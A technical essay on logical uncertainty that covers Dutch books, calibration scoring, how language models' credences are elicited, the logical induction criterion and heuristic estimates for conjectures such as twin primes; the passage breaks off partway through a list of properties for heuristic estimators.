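# Language models as bounded reasoners under logical uncertainty

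## Logical uncertainty and what a model's probability is

Arithmetic determines the digit at position 10^100 in the decimal expansion of pi. A short program would print it if a computer could run for long enough, but no existing computer can. Someone who had to bet on that digit being a 7 could still sensibly give it a probability of 10%. This probability is strange because, as Yuan observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the digit isn't random, and nobody has even proved that pi is normal, a property that would make each digit appear a tenth of the time.

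Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth already follows from what one knows, because one has not done the computation or found the proof. Mathematicians live with it whenever they call a conjecture likely. It also comes in finer grades than a flat 10%: before trying any divisors, a reasonable credence that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, which for N near 10^100 is roughly 1 in 230. (A credence is the probability a reasoner assigns to a claim.)

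Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to assess claims like these whenever a user asks what a program will print or whether a proof can work. Like people, they have limited time to compute an answer, and they will give a probability if asked. To judge those probabilities, we need a standard that a reasoner with limited computing time can meet. We also need to decide what counts as a model's probability, which is less obvious than it sounds.

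### Why the standard theory forbids 10%

A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms, given the logical relations among the claims. Yuan's version has three rules: a trivial truth gets probability 1, logically equivalent claims get equal probability, and the probability of a claim A equals the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B".

The second rule excludes a probability of 0.1. Suppose a reasoner is certain of the usual axioms of arithmetic. Either "the digit is 7" or its negation follows from those axioms. If the claim follows, then given the axioms it is equivalent to a triviality such as 0 = 0, so its probability must be 1, and if the negation follows, its probability must be 0. A coherent reasoner can be uncertain about statements that the axioms leave open, but must assign probability 1 to every theorem, however long its shortest proof.

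Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian updating also relies on it. Calculating how probable some evidence is under a hypothesis requires knowing what the hypothesis implies, as the entry on logical uncertainty at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, points out.

Philosophers encountered the same problem in the logic of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka analysed knowledge using possible worlds. On this analysis, a person knows a claim if it is true in every world compatible with what they know. Theorems are true in all of these worlds, so everyone knows every theorem. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example of Robert Stalnaker's to show how badly this fits real people. William III of England could consider whether England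 could avoid war with France. The claim that it can is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and either it can avoid nuclear war with France or it cannot". In possible-worlds semantics, he must therefore know both claims or neither, though he had no concept of nuclear war.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) traces the complaint about probability theory back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. The statistician Leonard Savage later illustrated it with a bet on a remote digit of pi. The theory would require the bettor to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking opened a 1967 essay with Savage's puzzle and replied that it arose for logical consequence in general, not just for pi.

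*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives a more everyday example. A first-year student who has just learned truth tables has to decide whether the formula (((p → q) → p) → p) is a logical truth, which it is. Surely the student may be less than certain at the start and grow more confident as each row of the table comes out true. Under the theory, however, the student is irrational for being uncertain before the last row.

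### The two-ticket Dutch book

One might simply drop the offending rule. The trouble is that the best-known argument for coherence seems to bring it back. Pettigrew sets out its premise like this: a reasoner with credence p in a claim should pay any price below p dollars for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is true. (The converse holds as well, so that the reasoner should sell such a ticket for any price above p.)

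Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.60 in A and 0.55 in not-A. A bettor can sell it both tickets for 1.15, or slightly less. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps about 0.15. A set of bets that are each fair by the reasoner's own credences but together guarantee it a loss is called a Dutch book. The reasoner is also sure to lose if its credences add up to less than 1. If they are 0.40 and 0.45, the bettor buys both tickets for 0.85 and collects 1.

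The reasoner that assigns 0.10 to "the digit is 7" and 0.90 to "the digit is not 7" avoids this Dutch book because its prices sum to 1, but it still loses to a bettor who has computed the digit. If the digit is 7, the bettor buys the ticket on "the digit is 7" from the reasoner for $0.10 and collects a dollar. If it isn't, the bettor sells the reasoner that ticket for $0.10 and never pays out. The digit is the same in every logically possible world, so the loss is as certain as before, and this is also a Dutch book under the usual definition.

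The first loss is surely a worse failing than the second, though. Exploiting the first reasoner only requires noticing that A and not-A exclude each other, while exploiting the second requires a computation that nobody can carry out. A standard for limited reasoners should rule out the first set of credences and allow the second. Hacking proposed counting a loss as sure only if it occurs in every world the reasoner has not yet ruled out. Logical induction instead limits the bettor's computing power.

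The Alignment Forum entry states another worry about the 10% as a paradox. If a bettor assigns probability 0.5 to the googolth digit of pi being odd and 0.5 to its being even, one of these claims is false. Anything follows from a falsehood, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars, so the bet seems to be worth at least $500 million. For a limited reasoner, this argument fails because deriving the billion-dollar win requires a proof that the false claim is false, and a reasoner who had that proof would no longer assign the claim probability 0.5.

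### Scoring credences

Even without requiring logical omniscience, we still need a way to score a reasoner's credences. Researchers commonly use expected calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC. Suppose a reasoner gives 0.9 to five claims about large numbers, four of which are true, and 0.3 to five others, one of which is true.

Calibration is how closely credences match frequencies. About 70% of the claims given a credence of 0.7 should be true. This reasoner is slightly miscalibrated, since 80% of the claims it gave 0.9 were true and 20% of the claims it gave 0.3 were true. Expected calibration error groups the credences into bins and averages the gap between mean credence and observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. Both gaps here are 0.10, so the error is 0.10.

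The Brier score is the mean squared difference between credence and outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. At credence 0.9, the four true claims contribute 0.01 each and the false one adds 0.81. At 0.3, the true claim contributes 0.49 and the four false ones add 0.09 each. The total is 1.70, so the mean over the ten claims is 0.17.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Of the 25 pairs, 16 are in the right order, 8 are tied and 1 is reversed, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80.

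| Credences on the ten claims | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the first five, 0.3 on the rest | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 on the first five, 0.2 on the rest | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The bottom row shows why nobody should trust calibration alone. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, stress that a forecaster who always gives the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about any particular case. They add that calibration depends on the set of questions as much as on the forecaster. If we keep only the questions a model got wrong, any credence above zero in its answers is miscalibrated.

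The Brier score reflects both faults. It equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating likely claims from unlikely ones (the resolution), plus a term for how mixed the outcomes were. For the top row, that is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

Under logical uncertainty, a reasoner can be right to give every claim the same probability. A reasoner who always gives 10% to "this digit is 7" over many far digits of pi can expect a Brier score of about 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.5, while an omniscient reasoner would score 0 and 1. But no reasoner can expect to beat the constant guess without computing the digits. Poor ranking therefore counts against a reasoner only where a calculation it had the resources to do would have told the claims apart.

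### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions or more, that developers train to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers also train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

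Each run of the network passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer immediately can do little computation first. It can do more by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer, each line of which becomes input for the next. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) produced one by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewards right answers.

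A language model's probabilities concern the next token. The probability that a text continues with "7" differs from the probability that the digit is 7. Getting the second from the first requires a procedure, which researchers call elicitation.

### Four ways to elicit a credence

The oldest current method uses token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and read off the probability of the token for "true". Matta and colleagues divide the probability of "true" by the sum for "true" and "false", while *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of "true" alone. If a model put 0.60 on "true", 0.20 on "false" and the rest on other tokens, its credence would be 0.75 under the first method and 0.60 under the second. One can also have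 the model answer with a number and average the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. In Freedman and Toni's example, the model put probability 0.803 on "95", 0.179 on "90" and small amounts on three others, for a weighted average of about 94.

A second method is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* shows the model its own full response and asks for a confidence from 0 to 100. This method works on any model, even if the developer keeps its token probabilities private, but it relies on the model having some access to information about its own reliability and being able to express that as a number.

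Agreement among samples measures a model's credence without self-report. One asks the model the same question many times with random sampling and groups the answers that mean the same. If 12 of 16 samples give one answer, the model's credence in that answer is 0.75. The shares for a single question always sum to 1, while probabilities requested separately may not. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the two methods by finding the majority answer and then averaging the confidence stated in the samples that reached it.

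Finally, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing the next token. The training target determines what a probe measures. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another, not whether they would be right. The probe made this prediction before the model had written a word.

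### Why the methods disagree

Ghosh and colleagues compared three of these methods on small open models of up to 7 billion parameters, using factual questions and school and competition mathematics. On the 842 questions where all three were available, stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.033, against 0.034 for the probe and 0.068 for agreement among ten samples. Brier scores reversed the order, with agreement at 0.147, the probe at 0.152 and stated confidence at 0.171. Always guessing the overall success rate of 28% would have given a Brier score of 0.202. Much like the bottom row of the table above, stated confidence, once calibrated, stayed near the overall success rate and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

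Matta and colleagues also found that agreement performed much better than the other methods on a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model answering factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.596 for the true/false token and 0.559 for the stated number. Scores from both weaker methods clustered near certainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the same limit on stated confidence in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, where probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence did little better than chance.

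Agreement between a model's samples matches its credence only if the model samples each answer in rough proportion to its credence in it. Matta and colleagues spell out this assumption, but nothing guarantees it. A rational agent rewarded only for right answers would give its single best guess every time. Asked for a far digit of pi, it might say 7 in all sixteen samples, and the agreement score would be 100% where the sensible credence is 10%. Agreement is also misleadingly high when a model repeats the same mistake in every calculation.

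Token probabilities have a different weakness in that they depend on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average probability of the answer's tokens was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 on the same answers, so it did better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt.

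The confidence a model states also varies with how it is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five verbal labels, and an offer to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. The rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The third format is in effect a bet, which a reasoner should take whenever its credence is above two-thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in about 27% of those.

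The Dutch book argument assumes that a reasoner has one price for each ticket, but these models' prices varied with how the question was asked. Larger models may well be steadier, but we should still treat a language model's credence as relative to a stated elicitation method and a stated amount of reasoning.

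## Logical induction as a standard for reasoners with limited computation

Logical induction keeps the Dutch book argument but limits the bettor's computing power. Credences meet this standard if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited money by betting against them while risking only a limited amount. *Logical Induction*, by five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proves that a computer program can meet the standard and that any program that does so has many of the properties one would hope for in a limited reasoner.

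The standard applies to a sequence of credences over time, because credences about logic should change with thought alone. Andrew Critch, a coauthor of *Logical Induction*, gives an example in his slides on the paper. Your credence that a ten-sided die will land on 7 should stay at 10% however long you think about it, but your credence that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 might be 10% after a minute, 1% after a day and 0 in the limit.

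### Prices, proofs and traders

On each day n, the reasoner posts a price P_n(A) between 0 and 1 for every sentence A of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The price is the reasoner's credence in A. If P_n(A) = 0.75, anyone may buy or sell, for 75 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if A is true. The paper calls a computable sequence of these price lists a market, though only the reasoner sets the prices.

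A deductive process proves more and more sentences. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 ⊆ …. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

These proofs determine which values the tickets could still have. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Every plausible world therefore makes exactly one of A and not-A true, from the first day. But in a plausible world a program may print both 0 and 1 on the same input, until the deductive process proves that it doesn't. This definition of plausibility makes Hacking's weaker notion of a sure loss precise.

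A trader is a program that produces a daily order to buy or sell some number of tickets on each sentence, given all prices up to and including that day's. It must write down its strategy for day n in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows like n² or n³, for example, rather than 2^n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same criterion, calls this particular limit not crucial to the definition. A tighter limit would allow a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

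A trader's order must also vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a sentence asserts that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and buyers profit. Otherwise it is false and sellers profit. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at any price the reasoner set. A trader that moves continuously from buying to selling does nothing at some price, and the reasoner can safely choose that price.

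On day n, the value of a trader's holdings in a plausible world W is the trader's cash, plus a dollar for each ticket it holds on a sentence true in W, minus a dollar for each such ticket it has sold. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

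A trader can come out ahead even if no ticket ever pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B on its own. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, spending $5. Once "A or B" is proved, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

### One trader over four days

The previous section's incoherent reasoner had credences of 0.60 in A and 0.55 in not-A. Suppose a trader treats these credences as ticket prices and, whenever they add up to more than 1, sells a number of tickets on each claim equal to the excess.

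| Day | Price of A | Price of not-A | Tickets sold on each | Cash received | Owed in every plausible world | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 | $0.1725 | $0.15 | $0.0225 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | $0.1100 | $0.10 | $0.0325 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.0325 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | $0.2400 | $0.20 | $0.0725 |

The trader never loses money, even though it has no information about whether A is true. It has not yet exploited the market, because exploitation requires unlimited profit and it has made only seven cents. If the excess stayed at 0.15 forever, the trader would gain 2.25 cents a day and its profit would grow without limit, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

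Suppose the excess shrinks and is 1/n dollars on day n. This trader's profit each day is the square of the excess, so its profits add up to about $1.64 and it doesn't exploit the market. A bolder trader that sells one full ticket on each every day collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Because of traders like this, a logical inductor's excesses must add up to a finite total over all days, as they do when the excess halves every day.

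With other logical relations, the trader may have to wait for its profit. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, and the market prices each of these outputs at 0.40 for some input. The trader sells one ticket on each and receives $1.20. Until the deductive process has worked out the answer, all three sentences may be true in some plausible world, where the trader's position is worth −$1.80. Afterwards the position is worth +$0.20 in every plausible world. To limit its risk, the trader must wait for earlier bets to settle before it opens many new ones. Its profits therefore grow slowly, but they grow without bound if the mispricing keeps recurring on new inputs.

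### Setting prices that no trader can beat

Every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, and the proof constructs one. The algorithm goes through a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, treating each pair as a trader. If the program outputs a valid strategy for the day within its time limit, the algorithm uses that strategy. Otherwise, the trader makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears in this list.

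The algorithm runs versions of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each version's orders so that its losses can't exceed its budget in any plausible world. It then merges the traders into one, including the first n of them by day n and giving the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the merged trader's losses to $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, so the algorithm only has to prevent the merged trader from exploiting it.

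It does so by working out the merged trader's order before posting prices. Suppose two traders bet on A. At price p, one orders 0.9 − p tickets and the other 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale, and the first has twice the weight. The orders cancel when 2(0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 0, so the algorithm posts p = 0.7. With many sentences, the order for each can depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that there are prices at which the merged trader places no order on a sentence, buys it at a dollar or sells it at zero, none of which can make a profit. Since the exact prices may be irrational, the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the merged trader's gain on day n to at most 2^−n dollars in every world. Its gains over all days then come to less than a dollar.

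This brute-force search must check, for each candidate list of prices, the possible truth assignments to the sentences in play, of which there can be 2^m for m sentences. *Logical Induction* gives no running time, because the time depends on how one orders the traders and the fractions, but it calls the runtime "abysmal" and says that logical inductors are not for practical use. It compares the algorithm to Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal that predicts data by weighting every computable hypothesis according to its simplicity.

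### What follows from the criterion

Nearly all the theorems have proofs of the same form. If the prices lacked some good property, a simple trader could exploit this to profit without limit, so a logical inductor's prices must have that property.

Prices settle down, for instance. For each sentence A, P_n(A) approaches a limit P_∞(A) as n grows. If the price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent:

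- P_∞(A) = 1 if the axioms prove A, and P_∞(A) = 0 if they refute it.
- P_∞(A or B) = P_∞(A) + P_∞(B) if the axioms prove that A and B are not both true.

So a logical inductor approaches logical omniscience. This alone is a modest achievement, because a program that gave every sentence probability 0 and changed this to 1 on finding a proof would also give every theorem 1 in the limit. The more useful results about logical inductors concern the probabilities they assign before proofs are found. These results apply to sequences of sentences A_1, A_2, A_3, … in which the nth sentence is quick to write down but may be very slow to prove.

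If every sentence in such a sequence is a theorem, then P_n(A_n) → 1. Take again the slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, and suppose no general proof of this exists, so one can only run the program on each input. Let A_n be the sentence that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Confirming A_n might take until day 2^n, but for all large enough n, the price of A_n is already close to 1 by day n. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

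A logical inductor learns relations between sentences in the same way. If exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true for each n, then P_n(A_n) + P_n(B_n) + P_n(C_n) → 1, even while nobody can tell which one is true. If exactly three out of every seven sentences are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3.

Other sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can find. A sequence of decidable sentences A_n is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences approaches p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient program could select, even if the program can consult the market's prices. (The full definition allows fractional weights.) For such a sequence, P_n(A_n) → p. If far digits of pi are this unpredictable, a logical inductor's price for "this digit is 7" approaches 10% and stays near there until the inductor has the means to compute the digit. Logical induction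 thus recommends a credence that ordinary probability theory forbids.

A logical inductor is calibrated if the relevant averages converge. Suppose a sequence has one sentence per day, and some of the sentences get a probability between a and b on their own day. If the fraction of these that are true converges, its limit lies between a and b. Similarly, for any selection of sentences that an efficient program could make, if the average difference between probability and truth value converges, it converges to zero.

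The share of true sentences may never settle, though. For example, sentences might come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with every sentence in a cluster true if a particular, very remote digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50% is right for each sentence. Yet after one huge cluster of true sentences, nearly all the sentences the reasoner priced at 50% will have been true, and it will look very badly calibrated. The gap between the share and the price does go to zero if an efficient program can determine whether the earlier sentences in the selection were true before the reasoner has to price the next one.

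The last group of theorems concerns a reasoner's credences about its own future credences. Let f(n) be some later day, and write E_n for the expectation that the reasoner's prices imply on day n. Then

P_n(A_n) − E_n[P_f(n)(A_n)] → 0.

Today's price comes to equal today's expectation of the later price, which is called the martingale property. The reasoner may be certain that the price will move a lot, but it cannot expect the price to rise or fall on average. If an efficient program could predict a rise, a trader could profit by buying today and selling later.

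A related theorem shows that a logical inductor trusts its later probabilities. Roughly, E_now[A | P_later(A) > p] is at least p. For example, conditional on later giving A a probability above 95%, a logical inductor should now give A at least 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for A is low. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, because a sentence about its own future probability can be false exactly when that probability is high.

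### How little this settles at a finite time

A logical inductor remains a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days, even if all its prices on day 23 are set to zero. A finite record of prices, however absurd, therefore cannot show whether a reasoner meets the logical induction criterion.

Even without such tampering, the prices on a given day can be badly incoherent. The paper gives the example of a day 17 on which "A and B" is priced at 0.12 and B alone at 0.01, which would make the conditional probability of A given B 1,200%.

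There is no general way to compute how long the errors last. No program can take any theorem and a margin ε and return a day after which the price is sure to stay above 1 − ε. Such a program would let us decide whether any sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do. We would search for a proof of the sentence and at the same time check, for smaller and smaller margins, whether its price is ever at or below 1 − ε after the returned day. If the sentence is a theorem, the price always passes this check and the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the price eventually fails the check for some margin.

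The construction bounds a trader's total profit. The merged trader never gains more than $1, and its other members never lose more than $2 combined, so trader k with budget b can earn at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Our seller of A and not-A never loses, so a budget of $1 is enough for it. If it were hundredth on the list, the bound would be about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. It can gain at most $1 a day, so the guarantee would allow more than 10^30 days of incoherence as crude as pricing A and not-A at more than $1 combined.

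The theory also puts few constraints on the prices of sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and its calibration theorems don't cover these sentences. Their limiting prices must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the price of a complicated sentence can get closer to either end than the price of a simple one. Almost any value within these limits is allowed if it is coherent with the prices of other sentences. For example, for every computable function f, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to assign a price near 1, as n grows, to the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than f(n). But its limiting price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" need not be high.

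The theory also does not supply probabilities for particular conjectures. The paper opens with the question of how much Yitang Zhang's 2014 bound on the gaps between primes should raise one's credence in the twin prime conjecture. Logical induction does not answer this question, and two logical inductors can give different answers for as long as the conjecture stays open.

### From the criterion to tests of a model

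No fixed language model satisfies the logical induction criterion. Suppose a model has frozen weights, a limit on its reasoning and a deterministic way of eliciting its credences, and we post those credences as prices every day. The prices never change, so they already equal their limits. For this market to be a logical inductor, the model would have to give exactly 1 to every theorem and less than 1 to every other sentence. We could then use the model's credences to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no algorithm can do. Every such model fails, however good it is, so we can't use the criterion to tell good models from bad ones.

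The traders in the proofs are more useful because each one tests for a specific fault, and we can run it on a finite batch of questions.

| Property in the limit | Trader that profits from its absence | Finite test |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of exclusive and exhaustive claims add up to 1 | Sells the whole set when the total is above 1, buys it when below | Ask for credences on many new sets and compute the guaranteed profit |
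| Theorems from an easy pattern get prices near 1 | Buys any that are cheap | Generate true claims by a simple rule, at sizes too large to check directly |
| Pseudorandom claims get their frequency | Buys below the frequency, sells above it | Compare credences on many far digits with 10% |
| Among claims priced near p, a share p are true | Bets against the price band where the shares differ | Count the truths among claims in that band |
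| Today's price equals the expected later price | Buys before a predictable rise and sells after it | Elicit credences before and after further reasoning and see whether the change was predictable |

For large sets of related claims, a linear program can find the most profitable bets. For the last row, a statistic called the Martingale Score measures how well a model's initial credence predicts its later revision.

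These tests replace unlimited profit over infinitely many days with steady profit on new questions. They also replace the polynomial time limit with a bettor who does much less computing than the model did to produce its answers. Neither replacement follows from the theorems, which let a logical inductor post any prices at all in its early days. But a poor model can't be defended on the grounds that it is still in its early days, because the same defence would excuse a finite reasoner that gave probability zero to every sentence. The case for the tests has to rest on the principle that limited computation excuses an error only if avoiding it would have taken computation the reasoner didn't have.

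A single contradiction therefore proves little. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that a conjecture about elliptic curves, now known as the modularity theorem, implies Fermat's last theorem. A mathematician in 1980 who gave the conjecture 60% and Fermat's last theorem 50% was therefore incoherent, but nobody at the time could have pointed it out. Any reasoner that isn't omniscient will have contradictions like this among its credences, and finding them all is as hard as finding all the proofs. Even a contradiction that is easy to find loses the reasoner only a small sum if it happens once. In a language model, a single contradiction may also come from random sampling or the wording of one question.

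The case is different for a model that gives A and not-A a total of 1.15 on one new question after another, because the bettor only needs to add two numbers and compare the sum with 1. A large model performs billions of operations to produce a single token, so a lack of computation is hardly an excuse. Answering the two questions in separate conversations, without seeing the other answer, is not much of an excuse either, because the model could have treated every negated question as the original question and subtracted the result from 1. The excuse is stronger for seven claims of which exactly three are true, because no such simple method exists.

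Averages can hide a pattern like this. If the totals alternate between 1.15 and 0.85, their mean is 1, but the trader sees each price before it bets, so it profits both times by selling at 1.15 and buying at 0.85. Random noise in a model's answers is therefore a flaw when those answers are used as prices. Averaging many samples before posting a price might remove the noise, but it would take many times as much computation.

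Tests that depend on which claims are true need more caution, because a bettor who doesn't know the answers can win by luck. If a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 claims and 60 turn out true, the gap is five standard errors, provided that the claims are independent. If they all depend on a few underlying facts, as in the clusters of digit claims, the same result may be almost no evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong.

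We need both kinds of test because a model could pass the one in the first row of the table by always dividing its credence evenly among the options. It would never contradict itself, but it would give "this digit is 7" and "this digit is not 7" 50% each. A trader who knew only that there are ten digits could sell the model tickets that pay $1 if the digit is 7, at 50 cents each, and gain about 40 cents a ticket on average.

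## Estimates from heuristic arguments

Logical induction does not settle what probability a reasoner should now give the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Number theorists have a short argument that the conjecture is almost certainly true, and they use the same argument to estimate how many such pairs lie below any given number. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed a standard for credences based on arguments of this kind. Under this standard, a credence should follow from the arguments the reasoner has considered, without the bettors used in logical induction. All three researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group.

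### Twin primes up to one million

A number near t is prime with probability about 1/ln t. If x is near t and the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/ln² t. We have no proof that they are independent, but we also start with no reason to expect that one being prime makes the other more or less likely to be prime. The presumption of independence is the rule that, without such a reason, we estimate the average of a product XY as the average of X times the average of Y, and revise the estimate if an argument later shows how X and Y are related.

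For N = 1,000,000, the simplest version of the estimate, N/ln² N, gives 5,239 pairs. This is too low, partly because it uses the density of primes near a million for the whole range, and smaller numbers are more often prime. Adding up 1/ln² t for every t from 2 to a million gives 6,247.

The true count is 8,169. Most of the gap comes from small divisors. If x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that neither is even would be 1/4. It is actually 1/2, because they are either both even or both odd, so correcting for this doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. Independence would give a chance of 4/9 that neither number is a multiple of 3, but the actual chance is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Correcting for this multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Every larger prime lowers it a little more.

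| Argument added | Factor | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.966 | 8,248 |

The last estimate is within 1% of the true count. If pairs occurred at random at the estimated rate, their number would typically vary by about √8,248, or 91, so an error of 79 is unremarkable. The first estimate was off by 1,922, about 24 times its typical variation.

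Christiano and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to chance, which they measure with a random model, from defeasibility, the possibility that someone will notice a relation that changes the estimate completely. Their probabilities cover only chance. For example, a random model of the primes gives probability 1 that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime, but this estimate collapses once someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even.

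The table also shows that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Accounting for divisibility by 2 moved the estimate from 1,922 too low to 4,325 too high. No estimator can avoid this entirely. Suppose three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, and their sum is in fact −1. A sensible reasoner that learns the first number is 1 moves its estimate of the sum from 0 to 1, which is further from the truth. Someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

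### How far a revision can go

Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, treating the sums aⁿ + bⁿ and the powers cⁿ as unrelated gives a 2.8% chance of any solution. Correcting for a small case checked by hand changes this to 2.3%, for common factors to 1.4%, for the uneven spacing of fourth powers to 1.7%, and for their remainders on division by 5 to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of small cases then raises the estimated chance of no solution to 99.99%.

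For n = 3, however, the same method predicts a solution with probability 1. The predicted solutions are so rare that finding none among numbers up to a million is only mild evidence against the prediction, since this would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But there are no solutions. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

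The method did better on Euler's 1769 conjecture that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The method predicts infinitely many solutions, spaced very far apart, and a counterexample appeared in 1988.

Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because they had to rely on their own judgement without a formal definition of a valid argument, and because they could not tell how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

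### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof and decides whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments, which may fall short of proof, and return a best guess at the expression's value. It would return a guess even with no arguments at all. To get a probability for a claim, one asks it to estimate a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 otherwise. The 2022 paper lists six properties that it should have:

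- **Constants.** The estimate of a constant is the constant itself.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** Adding an argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone.
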